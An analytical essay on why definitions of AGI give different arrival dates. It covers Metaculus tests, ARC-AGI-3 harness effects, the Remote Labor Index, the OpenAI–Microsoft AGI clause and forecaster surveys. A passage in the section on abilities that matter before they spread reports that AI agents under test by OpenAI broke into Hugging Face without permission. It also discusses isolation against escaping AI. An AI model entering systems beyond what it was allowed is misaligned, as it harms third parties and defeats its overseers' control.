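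In February 2026 Ethan Mollick, a Wharton School professor who studies AI, counted three of the four tests as passed. According to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026), he credited GPT-3 with the Winograd questions (2020), GPT-4 with the SAT (2023) and GPT-4.5 with the Turing test (2025). The first and last of these results are almost five years apart, though one person could pass all three tests in an afternoon.

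The detailed conditions make even this count doubtful. OpenAI's published scores for GPT-3 were just under 90 percent on the original Winograd questions and under 80 percent on Winogrande, the harder set that Metaculus names as an example. GPT-4 easily beat the required percentile on the SAT, but companies rarely disclose their exact training data, so outsiders can't confirm that it met the limit of fewer than ten SAT exams in that data. And a judge in a Turing test can often identify a chatbot by asking for something its makers trained it to refuse. A company could presumably build a model without those refusals, but Metaculus requires an actual system, and few companies want to sell one that passes itself off as human.

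Passes by three separate models also don't meet the Metaculus definition, which requires one "unified" system, integrated enough that it could, for example, explain its reasoning on an SAT problem or describe what it sees during the game. Without that rule, a developer could put four specialised programs behind one interface and call the result general. One such program already existed when the question opened. GamesBeat's *OpenAI made a system that’s better at Montezuma’s Revenge than humans* describes a 2018 program whose best version found 22 of the 24 rooms and occasionally all of them. It had trained for far more than 100 hours and could not have read exam questions.

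The bet between Marcus and Brundage, by contrast, refers to "AI systems" in the plural, so eight systems with one skill each could apparently win it for Brundage. An employer who can buy all eight may not care that they are separate, but eight programs that can't combine their skills are a poor example of general intelligence.

A newer model would probably pass the SAT and Winograd tests that its predecessors passed, so the rule itself may no longer be much of an obstacle. But somebody has to run all four tests on the same model, and researchers have little reason to repeat an old exam they expect the model to pass.

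### The game and the pause button

By Mollick's count, only *Montezuma's Revenge* was left, a video game in which a figure has to collect keys, climb ladders and avoid skulls. Rewards are rare, so a program that learns by trial and error gets little guidance.

In whybyfire's *Pushing Operator to the Limit with Video Games*, a tester argued that Operator, an early OpenAI agent that could use a computer, had already satisfied the game requirement as originally intended. He had built a simpler platform game, which Operator finished after he explained several times how its ladder worked. He blamed most of Operator's trouble on poor vision, and accepted that the real game was far too hard for it. This is weak evidence for a pass, because Metaculus requires learning from the picture, and much of what Operator learned came from the tester's explanations.

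Astra can see much better, but it thinks slowly, which raises the question of whether it may pause the game to think. An enthusiast known as CozyBlaze faced this problem in September 2026 with *Portal*, a three-dimensional puzzle game. The software paused the game while Astra considered its next inputs, then let it run while Astra carried them out, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra model autonomously completes Portal in 24 hours*. Astra finished *Portal* in about 24 hours, but the video with the pauses removed lasts only about two.

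If someone used the same method for *Montezuma's Revenge*, a ruling would depend on whether time is measured in the game or in the real world. The phrase "the equivalent of" real-time play suggests game time, since researchers normally run Atari games at whatever speed suits their computers. On that reading, the game can be paused for any length of time. A sceptic could answer that pausing makes the game easier, because a person at an Atari console has to jump before the skull arrives. CozyBlaze's software also told Astra where its character was standing, which would break the rule that the system must work from the picture alone.

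Metaculus leaves such disputes to a majority vote of the question's author and two AI experts he chooses. The question was still open in October 2025, and by Mollick's count one of its tests had yet to be passed in February 2026. Metaculus will keep the question open until 2200 if necessary.

If the panel decides that a system qualifies, the question resolves to the day someone first publicly described that system and its abilities. The panel could meet in 2028 and settle on a day in 2026, so the official date may already have passed.

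### Astra and seventy years of proposals

A week after Astra's release, AGI Society, which supports a research conference and a journal on AGI, compared the model with many of the tests researchers have proposed since Turing. It concluded that no empirical test of AGI is generally accepted.

Its list shows how differently people have imagined reaching AGI. The Lovelace test requires a machine to create something that its designers can't explain from the way they built it. In the Robot Student Test, a machine enrols at a university and earns a degree like any other student. José Hernández-Orallo and David Dowe's Anytime Universal Intelligence Test tests a machine in computer-generated environments and allows for machines that think at very different speeds. Others involve robot arms, driverless cars or a program that runs its own scientific experiments.

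Nobody has tested Astra on most of a list like that. For the Turing and Lovelace tests, the comparison relies on evidence from earlier GPT models. This is reasonable because a successor usually keeps its predecessor's skills, but Astra may not have kept them all. Live Science reports that it did worse than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, in tests of customer service, scientific programming and reasoning over long documents.

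AGI Society found direct results for mathematics, computer use, programming and professional work. OpenAI reported 97.6 percent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level problems, but 57.9 percent on Terminal-Bench 4.0, where a model does technical jobs by typing commands. Results exist for the tests that a company can run cheaply on a server, but almost none exist for the rest.

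A missing result can be mistaken for a failure. "No system has passed the Robot Student Test" may mean that AI isn't good enough or that no university has enrolled an AI system. The unmet rows in the opening table mix these two explanations to some extent, though there is direct evidence that AI falls short of the charter's definition.

### Puzzles and paid work

Two recent tests show how far apart the dates can be for a single model. ARC-AGI-3 measures how well an AI can work out the rules and goal of an unfamiliar game without instructions. The Remote Labor Index measures the share of real freelance projects on which an AI's work is at least as good as a human professional's. Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025), and Anthropic published the latest scores in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026).

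| Test | Best score when new | GPT-6 Astra | High score in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3, standard harness | Under 1% (March 2026) | 62.7% | 70.3% (GPT-6.2 Astra) |
| ARC-AGI-3, adapted harness | No result | 99.9% | 100% (GPT-6.2 Astra) |
| Remote Labor Index | 2.5% (October 2025) | About 21% | 41.3% (Claude Fable 5.2) |

At its launch, the ARC Prize Foundation presented ARC-AGI-3 as a test that would warn people when AGI arrived. Chollet said that any rapid improvement would be real progress, according to Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*. Scores were low at first. Around the start of June, ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* announced a record of 1.5 percent, at a cost of more than $10,000. By August, GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 7.8 percent. Astra came out on September 3 and nearly finished the test.

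Yet Astra could satisfactorily complete only about one freelance project in five. Someone who defined AGI by quick learning in new environments might have celebrated in September, but anyone who wanted to replace a freelance designer had good reason not to. Someone who followed the index that the testing firm Artificial Analysis compiles from many tests might have noticed no change. Live Science reports that Astra scored 61 on it, the same as Sol.

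The index of freelance work is also the best available evidence on the charter's definition, although it covers only work that can be delivered online. Claude Fable 5.2 did acceptable work on 41.3 percent of the projects, which falls short of both "outperform" and "most" in the definition. One of the companies may have a stronger model internally, but nobody has shown that such a model meets the definition.

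### How the harness moves the date

During a game of ARC-AGI-3, the harness sends the model a new request before each move, so the harness determines what the model can carry over from earlier moves. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes two harnesses. The standard one lets the model write notes and keep them. The adapted one, which ARC Prize calls a provider adapter, also preserves the model's own reasoning and condenses it when the conversation gets long.

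Using the adapter affected Astra's score more than changing its reasoning effort did. With the standard harness, the score rose from 38.6 percent at medium effort to 62.7 percent at the maximum. With the adapter, it never fell below 98 percent over the same range, and TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* found that it still reached 96.7 percent with reasoning switched off. Using the adapter also cost less, because Astra did not have to keep working out the same things.

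If people had agreed that AGI would arrive when an AI scored 90 percent on ARC-AGI-3, OpenAI would have reached it on September 3, 2026, using the adapter. With the standard harness, it would still not have reached it in mid-November, when GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 percent, a figure that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. The choice of harness alone therefore moves the date by at least ten weeks. With a pass mark of 60 percent, it would not have changed the date.

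OpenAI and ARC Prize had argued about this before Astra. In August, OpenAI ran Sol with its own settings and claimed a higher score than the official 7.8 percent, enough to beat Anthropic's Opus 5. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, OpenAI argued that every benchmark measures a model together with the technical setup around it, while ARC Prize wanted the same setup for everyone so that it could compare companies fairly.

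For dating AGI, OpenAI has the better argument. A crossing date depends on what a whole AI system can do, and a customer who buys a system gets the software along with the model. Keeping a train of thought is also a general ability, unlike a hint about the puzzles. ARC Prize's rule makes more sense for ranking models. But OpenAI's argument makes the crossing date depend on the best possible software, so the date is always provisional. Better software in December can show what a model from August could already have done, and any such correction makes the date earlier.

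Careless comparisons also exaggerate the jump. Many reports compared Astra's 99.9 percent with Sol's 7.8 percent, although the two results came from different harnesses. TNW admits that its own launch coverage did this. On the standard harness, the score rose from 7.8 to 62.7 percent, which is still an enormous increase. OpenAI's own figure for Astra also changed, from 98.6 percent in a draft given to journalists before the launch to 99.9 percent on the final page. Both figures appear in ARC Prize's results, 98.6 at maximum reasoning effort and 99.9 a couple of settings lower, so OpenAI probably switched to the better run. The difference hardly matters at 99 percent, but if a model were close to the pass mark, the choice of run could decide the date on which it passed.

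### Why a full score isn't a definition

ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Astra needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96 percent of the levels, so it met the efficiency half of the definition on these games. But the games don't show that it can acquire every skill a human can. The foundation's president, Greg Kamradt, had said from the start that a full score would not prove AGI, and he maintained that after testing Astra. Unlike most of life, the games are closed worlds with fixed rules, in which the same action always has the same effect. Walsh adds, in Information Age's *OpenAI says the AGI era is here*, that the test covers one specific part of intelligence, the ability to reason and adapt in new situations.

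The same model, Astra, did less well in *Minecraft*, a more open game. It got further than any other AI in a 141-hour test, but Tom's Hardware's *'Defeated' GPT-6 Astra model spent several hours just farming potatoes* reports that it lost its way after an exploding monster killed it.

ARC Prize says its tests measure the "residual gap" between AI and AGI. It makes a harder test whenever AI catches up, and ARC-AGI-3 is the third. This is a sensible way to do research, but a full score shows only that one part of the gap has closed. Anyone who had defined AGI as passing the first test would have had to accept a much earlier date.

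Benchmarks also tend to be met early, even without cheating, because a task with a clear right answer is easy to test and companies can train models on it by rewarding right answers. In January 2026, Planned Obsolescence (2026) predicted what AI would be able to do by the end of the year, and in August it reviewed those predictions. Mathematics was well ahead of the forecasts. Several systems had achieved perfect scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July, whereas in 2025 none had solved the hardest problem. But according to the blog, it was unclear whether an AI could organise a child's birthday party for 20 guests, and certainly none could yet run a wedding for 100. The forecast tasks were chosen partly because they were easy to specify, which the blog says makes them disproportionately easy for AI.

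If she is right, a date based on benchmarks will usually be earlier than a date based on the messy work the benchmarks represent. Her checks also show that precise wording doesn't always help. She had forecast that AI might write a paper good enough for a top mathematics journal. By August AI had settled more than a dozen open questions, but readers told her it still couldn't explain its results well enough to write the paper, and she had to call her prediction ambiguous.

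*How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence* extends the idea of secret questions with a "Turing-AGI Test", in which a judge designs any experience she likes, such as a wedding. This would measure generality much better than a fixed list, but a stricter judge would give a later date for AGI.

### The smallest spread

The spread depends on which rows of the opening table count as definitions of AGI. If the Turing test counts, the spread is already at least 20 months, from March 2025 to December 2026, and it will keep growing until AI meets the last definition.

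It is fairer to leave out the Turing test, since few researchers would now accept a five-minute conversation as proof of AGI. The earliest remaining candidate is the definition that Chen and his co-authors defended in February 2026. If they were right that language models already met it, the spread is at least ten months, the smallest figure based on a broad definition that people defend. Starting from Forrester's announcement would reduce it to three months, but it would be strange to call a system general when it needs close supervision in a single domain. A critic who thinks AI has not yet met any reasonable definition will say that the spread hasn't begun.

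Nobody can calculate the final figure, because the charter's definition still has no date. The Remote Labor Index gives a rough sense of the scale. Its best score rose by about three percentage points a month between October 2025 and November 2026. If it kept rising at that rate, AI would do acceptable work on half of the projects in early 2027 and on 90 percent of them in the spring of 2028. This projection is unreliable, since the best score in Anthropic's table nearly doubled from one model to the next, and progress could just as easily stall on the hardest projects. But even on this one test, at that rate, someone who reads "most" as half would give a date more than a year earlier than someone who reads it as 90 percent.

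## Whether declaring AGI changes anything

If AI meets one definition of AGI a year or more before another, the gap matters only if meeting a definition has consequences. In May 2025 the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect AI to spread slowly, argued on their blog, AI Snake Oil, that it has few consequences. In their view, AGI is not a milestone, and a company that declares it, under any definition, gives businesses, governments and safety researchers no reason to change their plans.

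### The case against a milestone

Narayanan and Kapoor contrast AGI with the atomic bomb. The Manhattan Project had a real milestone because the explosion was unmistakable and the bomb affected the war and world politics almost at once. They expect no such observable moment for AGI, because no particular level of ability has special significance, and they expect its effects to arrive slowly.

The main reason for the delay is diffusion, which Narayanan and Kapoor expect to take decades, as it did with electricity and computers. They note that annual growth averaged less than 3 percent even during the Industrial Revolution, which was remarkable for how long growth continued. They also expect that as machines make one kind of work cheap, people will move to work that machines can't yet do, so what counts as "most economically valuable work" will keep changing.

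Narayanan and Kapoor also object to the definition in OpenAI's charter. Whether AI outperforms people at their jobs depends partly on what people let it do. For example, medical researchers run experiments on patients, and Narayanan and Kapoor don't think society should or will let AI do that by itself on a large scale. Without that permission, AI can't do the whole job, however capable it is. On this reading, the charter's definition describes a state of the world rather than a property of a machine, so no laboratory test could show that a new model meets it. People could recognise AGI only after seeing what it did.

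Narayanan and Kapoor also address the fear, separate from these economic questions, that AGI is the point at which people lose control of machines. They distinguish capability, which is how well a system solves the tasks it gets, from power, which is how far it can change its surroundings. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, includes both in his description of "powerful AI". Proving unsolved theorems is a capability, while ordering materials and directing experiments are powers that people can withhold. If people can withhold power, no level of capability makes it impossible for them to stay in control. Narayanan and Kapoor expect companies to have commercial reasons to supervise their AI, and they want regulators to reinforce those reasons where necessary.

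They are equally doubtful that the first country to build AGI would dominate the rest. Knowledge about AI spreads quickly, and in 2025 they estimated that Chinese companies were at most 6 to 12 months behind American ones. A lead of a few months matters little if it takes decades to put the technology to use.

### A poor goal for research

In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) also argue against aiming for AGI, but they are more concerned with how this aim affects science. The 16 researchers describe six "traps" that make it harder to choose good goals, and they say talk of AGI makes these traps worse.

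One trap is an illusion of consensus, in which people use the same word without noticing that they want different things. Another is bad science, because researchers can interpret almost any result as progress towards AGI if nobody has specified what would count as failure. People also tend to treat the choice of definition as purely technical when it is partly political. A definition based on economic value, for example, ranks paid work above everything else that people do. Such goals can win because of money or luck rather than merit, which the group calls a "goal lottery". The fifth trap, "generality debt", is that developers put off deciding what a tool is for by calling it general. The last is that the field leaves out some people and disciplines when it sets its goals.

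Blili-Hamelin and colleagues would rather the field have many specific goals, chosen with the help of more disciplines and communities. If it must have a single goal, they suggest supporting and benefiting human beings. That goal is at least as hard to test for as AGI, but the values behind it are explicit.

The argument that the idea of AGI can steer research and attract money is in tension with the claim that a declaration changes nothing. Announcing AGI's arrival might have the same effects. Both arguments can still be right, because people's beliefs about AGI can have large effects even if AI doesn't suddenly change when it meets a definition.

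The group accepts some contested concepts. People disagree about what privacy means, for instance, and that disagreement helps them adapt the idea to new circumstances. But two companies whose payments depend on a contested concept will eventually need an answer about whether it applies.

### The contract that depended on AGI

For nearly seven years, some of Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology depended on AGI not having arrived. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces the wording of this condition to July 2019, when Microsoft was investing its first $1 billion. OpenAI announced that it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling them.

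VentureBeat reported in November 2023 that the six members of OpenAI's nonprofit board, including Altman, Brockman and Toner, would decide whether the company had attained AGI as its charter defined it. Microsoft's licences would not cover any AGI system. Suzy Fulton, a lawyer who advises startups, found it unusual for a board to make such a decision, but pointed out that this board's duty was to OpenAI's mission. Anthony Casey, a law professor at the University of Chicago, saw no legal obstacle but foresaw a possible "big dispute" if the mission conflicted with Microsoft's interest in profit.

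Microsoft had no seat on that board. Later that month, four of the directors dismissed Altman as chief executive. According to court records that GeekWire examined, Microsoft's leaders found out 10 to 15 minutes before he did. Since the board did this without consulting Microsoft, its largest investor, it could presumably have declared AGI the same way.

By then the companies had apparently added a financial test. In December 2024 The Information reported that, under a 2023 agreement, OpenAI would reach AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits its earliest investors were entitled to, about $100 billion. The Decoder describes this as an addition to the charter's definition, so AI would have to outperform people at most valuable work and also be able to earn that much. At the time, OpenAI did not expect an annual profit until 2029.

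A dollar figure is more concrete than "most economically valuable work", but someone would still have to predict earnings, because the reported test is whether systems have the ability to generate the profit. Profit is also a poor measure of generality. A product that does one thing very well could earn $100 billion, while a fully general AI could earn very little if competitors sold equally good ones cheaply. The figure makes more sense as protection for investors, who would have had a chance at their full return before the terms changed.

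The companies did not publish that agreement, and accounts of it conflict. A source told The Information that Microsoft would get any technology OpenAI developed by 2030, whether or not it counted as AGI. In January 2025, Microsoft (2025) likewise announced that its access to OpenAI's intellectual property, its exclusive right to host OpenAI's programming interface and the companies' revenue sharing would continue through 2030. But GeekWire writes that a declaration by OpenAI's board would have cut Microsoft off from future models.

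The clause gave OpenAI bargaining power, whatever its exact terms. Fortune (2025) reports that OpenAI alone could decide when it had reached AGI, and that Microsoft was reportedly worried about a premature declaration. OODA Loop reports that Altman and other OpenAI executives believed they were close to being able to declare AGI, while Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, doubted that AGI could be reached. Microsoft pushed to remove the clause.

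Microsoft also had leverage. The 2019 deal let it block changes to OpenAI's structure, and OpenAI needed to restructure before the end of 2025 to receive new funding led by the investment firm SoftBank. The possibility of a declaration mattered in these negotiations even though OpenAI never made one.

### Replacing the trigger with dates

The companies reached a compromise on October 28, 2025. OpenAI would still be the one to declare AGI, but an independent expert panel would have to verify the declaration (OpenAI, 2025). OpenAI could therefore no longer end the arrangement by its declaration alone. It could still delay the verdict by not declaring AGI, since the panel's job began only after a declaration. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* noted that neither the panel's procedure nor its definition of AGI was clear.

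A verified declaration would have ended Microsoft's share of OpenAI's revenue, reportedly about 20 percent. OpenAI's revenue in 2025 was more than $20 billion, so a 20 percent share was worth at least $4 billion a year, or about $11 million a day. The daily figure is a rough guide to what the date of a declaration was worth, because the companies had also agreed to spread the payments over a longer period. Microsoft would have recovered part of the loss as a shareholder, since it owned about 27 percent of OpenAI.

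Microsoft also stood to gain from a declaration. The new terms let it build AGI itself, but until OpenAI declared AGI, any models Microsoft developed for that purpose with OpenAI's technology had to stay within limits on computing power.

The Decoder pointed out that the heads of both companies were disparaging the term "AGI" while these sums depended on AGI. On February 27, 2026, OpenAI announced new funding and partners, including Amazon. OpenAI and Microsoft said publicly that day that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for judging it had not changed (OpenAI, 2026). Two months later, they removed AGI from the terms.

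The table compares the October 2025 terms with those OpenAI (2026) published on April 27, 2026. The last entry on research methods comes from The Irish Times' *OpenAI and Microsoft loosen ties in revised AI deal*.

| What Microsoft receives | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Licence to models and products | Through 2032, including models developed after AGI | Through 2032 |
| Exclusive rights | Until AGI | None |
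| Confidential research methods | Until verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first | OpenAI is winding down the transfer, except where Microsoft needs the methods to sell products |
| Share of OpenAI's revenue | Until verified AGI | Through 2030, up to a total cap |

The new revenue payments are "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", which Willison takes to mean that the AGI clause no longer applies. According to Tech Trenches, Brockman confirmed this in September 2026, telling reporters there was "no contractual AGI triggering anymore".

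A disagreement about cloud computing had prompted the talks, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal*. OpenAI wanted to sell its products through Amazon, and Microsoft thought this might break their contract. Under the new terms, OpenAI can use any cloud provider. Microsoft no longer has to pay OpenAI a fifth of what it earns from selling OpenAI's models, or worry about a declaration of AGI. "We gave up exclusivity in return for certainty," a person familiar with Microsoft's position told the Financial Times, in a report carried by The Irish Times.

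OpenAI gave up the chance to end its payments early by reaching AGI. In return, it got a limit on what it would owe, which GeekWire, citing The Information, puts at $38 billion. If the rate is 20 percent, OpenAI would reach that limit after $190 billion in revenue. The chance it gave up was hard to value because OpenAI would have had to persuade a panel that it met a definition the public had never seen, and Microsoft would have had good reason to dispute the result. Ending the payments after 2030 requires no such judgment. OpenAI also hoped to go public, and future shareholders would want to know how much of its revenue it could keep.

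This history shows that Narayanan and Kapoor overstated their case in May 2025, since a declaration would then have had serious implications for at least one very large business. But those implications came from a contract, which the two companies could replace. They had billions of dollars and plenty of lawyers to help decide when AI becomes AGI, and they chose to make the question irrelevant. That is decent evidence that AGI is a poor milestone, at least for deciding when payments are due.

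### The promise to stop competing

OpenAI's charter contains another commitment that depends on AGI. If a safety-conscious project comes close to AGI first, OpenAI promises to stop competing with it and help it instead. The company worried that the last stage of AGI development could become a race without time for adequate safety precautions.

OpenAI's charter commits it to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival that is close to building AGI, typically when the rival has a better-than-even chance of success within two years. That point should come before AGI does, so a declaration that the rival had reached AGI would be too late. OpenAI would have to act on a forecast, and the charter doesn't specify who would make it or how to judge whether a rival is safety-conscious. The forecast would also depend on what counts as success. Suppose a forecaster gives a rival a 60 percent chance of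 building, within two years, AI that outperforms people at most work done on a computer, but only a 20 percent chance if physical work counts too. The charter would then call for OpenAI to step aside only if AGI doesn't have to do physical work.

A declaration by OpenAI about its own AI would matter in a different way, because the pledge in its charter applies only when another project comes close to AGI before OpenAI gets there. If OpenAI has already reached AGI, as Brockman personally believes, no rival can do so first and the pledge can't apply. If he is wrong but AGI is near, the pledge could apply now. By November 2026 Anthropic's best model was completing about twice as many freelance projects acceptably as Astra, so someone who thinks Astra nearly qualifies as AGI should probably give Anthropic a better-than-even chance of reaching it within two years. OpenAI has gone on competing,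 and might argue that the pledge was meant for a situation where one project is clearly in the lead, rather than several companies being close together.

Microsoft had a contract it could take to court, but nobody is in that position with OpenAI's promise to step aside for a rival, since the charter doesn't name the rival. Critics of OpenAI's restructuring have tried to hold the company to the broader principle behind the promise. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* quotes Brockman as saying that "our goal isn't to be the ones to build it" but to make sure AGI goes well for the world. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, state attorneys general required it to put its mission first in decisions about safety and security. Not For Private Gain welcomed this but regretted that the requirement didn't explicitly cover other decisions where commercial interests might conflict with the mission.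 Stepping aside for a rival would be both a safety decision and about the largest commercial decision OpenAI could make, so it's unclear how much the requirement would help.

### Abilities that matter before they spread

Most of Narayanan and Kapoor's case depends on AI having to spread through the economy before it matters much. But some abilities may matter without spreading at all. An AI that speeds up AI research, for example, needs only one user, the company that built it.

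Narayanan and Kapoor partly concede this. They think bottlenecks such as computing power and data will probably prevent a runaway loop, but they admit they could be wrong, in which case self-improving AI could cause some sudden changes, so they want early warning systems. They add that definitions of AGI don't help here, because AI could meet one while still being far from improving itself, or be close to improving itself without meeting one.

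In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had an "automated research intern", a goal it had set the previous autumn. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that the system can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. OpenAI's research organisation was recording 3.1 workdays by AI agents for every eight hours of human labour. In June the agents' total was still lower than the humans'. By mid-August the median researcher who used coding agents was using more than $600 worth of AI a day at OpenAI's public prices, and those at the 90th percentile more than $7,000.

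These figures measure effort rather than discoveries, and three days of an agent's work may be worth less than one day of a person's. People still set the priorities, and the agents rarely did high-level planning. Even so, OpenAI's way of doing research changed considerably within a few months, and that change didn't require hospitals or banks to adopt anything.

Hacking is another ability that can have immediate consequences. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR found that about 700 agents had taken part in the attack, in a brief investigation published that August. According to Help Net Security, OpenAI then paused some of its training while it strengthened security and monitoring.

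The break-in complicates the distinction between capability and power. Nobody had given those agents permission to enter another company's systems, but they were skilled enough to get in. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly reply that OpenAI had designed the test environment badly and that better isolation would have contained them. But isolation has to improve as AI gets better at escaping it, so people can't decide how much power an AI has without considering how capable it is.

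Neither example shows that AGI is a useful milestone. Each concerns a specific ability, and OpenAI had reason to respond whether or not anyone called its systems AGI.

The other reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is that a declaration can have effects because people believe it. A false rumour that a bank is failing can start a run on the bank. Similarly, a government that believes a rival country has AGI might spend heavily on a crash programme, even though the machines did not change on the day of the announcement. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that AI companies have enormous incentives to declare AGI, partly because their valuations may depend on having promised it. They would regard a crash programme as a mistake. They mainly claim that a declaration gives nobody a good reason to act, which can be true even if many people act on it.

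### After the welcome to the AGI era

The months since September 2026 offer a first, imperfect look at what happens when a leading company says that AGI is here or nearly here. No payment changed and no licence ended, because 129 days earlier OpenAI and Microsoft had removed the terms that tied these to an AGI declaration. Removing them also made the claim less risky to make. Under the October 2025 terms, a formal declaration would have gone to experts who could reject it, whereas Brockman risked only criticism in September.

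When Huang announced that AGI had arrived, Brockman shared the post and again left open which of three successive models had begun the AGI era, according to Business Today's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*. His claim was too vague for Microsoft's accountants to stop a revenue share because of it.

The most consequential reactions on record concerned danger. Live Science reports that OpenAI abandoned the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra because of safety concerns, and that AI executives jointly called for a slowdown in research. The Los Angeles Times reported that California sued OpenAI in November over the Hugging Face break-in, alleging inadequate safeguards. OpenAI and the state were responding to what particular systems had done or might do, which is roughly what Narayanan and Kapoor think people should do.

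The announcement may still have had some influence, but it came with the release of a much stronger model. If investors or politicians took AI more seriously that autumn, nobody can easily tell whether they were reacting to the model or to the word "AGI". Three months is also far too short to test a prediction about decades of diffusion.

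## How forecasters can ask about AGI

On October 8, 2026, the investor Nathan Benaich published that year's *State of AI Report*, which ends with nine predictions for the next 12 months. The last is "AGI 2027". Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, asks how anyone will grade it, since Benaich didn't define AGI. Benaich grades his own predictions every year, and when one has several conditions he scores it on all of them, but "AGI 2027" has no conditions to check. It is already wrong by the definition that Chen and his co-authors defended in *Nature*, because AGI arrived before 2027. It will probably also be wrong by a definition that includes plumbing, because AGI won't have arrived by the end of 2027.

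### Every task and every occupation

In October 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers, the largest survey of its kind at the time. They described the target in two ways. One was "high-level machine intelligence", when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The other was "full automation of labour", when machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply.

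| Chance of reaching the target | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 2027 | 2037 |
| 50 percent | 2047 | 2116 |

The median forecast for when machines will be able to do every occupation is 69 years later than the median for every task. It should be no later, because occupations are made up of tasks. If machines can do every task better than people, they can do every part of a surgeon's job, so they can do the job.

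*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review published by the research organisation RAND in April 2026, suggests that full automation takes longer because employers also have to deploy the machines. That would explain the order of the dates, but Grace and colleagues told people to consider feasibility, not adoption, in both questions. Some may have ignored the instruction, since "automation of labour" sounds like something that happens in workplaces. The earlier questions may also have affected the answers. Before giving a date for all occupations, people considered several particular jobs and named one they expected to be among the last that machines could do. Thinking about the hardest job probably makes automating all of them seem harder.

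The survey's answers also changed over time. A year earlier, the medians were 2060 for tasks and 2164 for occupations. Even with one definition, changing how the question is asked can move the median by 10 to 15 years. For example, people give different answers when asked for the year the chance reaches 50 percent than when asked for the chance by a particular year.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) has newer figures, from a survey in April and May 2026. Its panel includes AI scientists, economists and people from industry, as well as "superforecasters", who have excellent records on shorter-term questions. The institute defined AGI as a commercially available system that meets two conditions:

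- In every mainly non-physical occupation, it can outperform a professional at the 90th percentile, on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks. The standard is how well people did these jobs in 2025.
- Running it costs no more than five times as much as equivalent human labour.

The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree, before 2100, that such a system exists. Assuming that happens, the experts' median date for it was 2050. Superforecasters also said 80 percent, and their median date was 2047.

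These experts gave AGI a 40 percent chance by 2050, which is half of 80 percent. Lee quotes the 2050 date but leaves out the "if". The experts' conditional chance rose from 50 percent in 2050 to 75 percent in 2065. The overall chance reaches 50 percent when the conditional chance reaches 62.5 percent, because 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5. If the conditional chance rises steadily between those years, that happens in about 2057. This is a rough figure, since it treats the panel's median answers as one person's beliefs.

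### Two questions on Metaculus

Metaculus has separate questions on "weakly general" and "general" AI. The weaker one combines the four tests described earlier, including *Montezuma's Revenge*. Longterm Wiki's *When Will the First General AI System Be Devised* has a copy of the stronger one, which also requires a single system to pass four tests:

- It must pass a two-hour Turing test in which people exchange text, images and audio, and the judges try hard to expose the machine.
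- It must be able to control a robot that assembles a detailed model of a Ferrari racing car from written instructions.
- It must average at least 90 percent on a large set of exam questions from many fields.
- It must solve a standard set of programming problems.

The table gives the community's median date for each question at various times.

| Date of forecast | Weakly general AI | General AI |
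|---|---|---|
| Early 2020 | 2050 | About 2070 |
| About 2023 | January 2026 | |
| December 2024 | December 2026 | |
| February 2025 | | April 2030 |
| February 2026 | | April 2033 |
| March 2026 | April 2028 | August 2032 |
| June 2026 | June 2028 | |
| Second half of 2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 |

The Decoder reported the median forecast of January 2026, which had been October 2042 a year earlier. That month has passed, and nobody has settled the question yet. In December 2024, the median on Anthony's question was December 11, 2026, which also looks too early unless the panel later backdates its answer.

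According to Longterm Wiki, the two medians were four years and four months apart in March 2026. On the latest Metaculus page they are September 3, 2027, and November 8, 2030, so the gap has shrunk to three years and two months. The robot is probably the main reason for the remaining gap, since AI is much better at exams than at handling small parts.

A headline that says only "Metaculus predicts AGI" could refer to either date. The forecast date for the stronger question moved three years later between February 2025 and February 2026, then more than two years earlier by the second half of 2026.

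A third question is how many months will pass between weakly general AI and the first superintelligent AI. The median answer is 28.1 months. Counting from September 2027, that gives January 2030, ten months before the median date for "general" AI. These forecasts could still be consistent, because medians don't add up exactly, far fewer people answered the third question, and a superintelligent AI might lack the robot needed to build the Ferrari. But the names of the questions are a poor guide to the order in which forecasters expect AI to meet the criteria.

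### What one percentage hides

Suppose a forecaster considers three definitions of AGI. The first covers a fixed set of tests on a computer, the second covers most office jobs, and the third covers most jobs of every kind. She weights each definition by how often she thinks people mean it.

| Invented definition | Chance that AI meets it by 2030 | Weight | Chance × weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer tests | 90% | 0.3 | 27% |
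| Most office jobs | 50% | 0.5 | 25% |
| Most jobs of every kind | 20% | 0.2 | 4% |
| **Total** | | **1.0** | **56%** |

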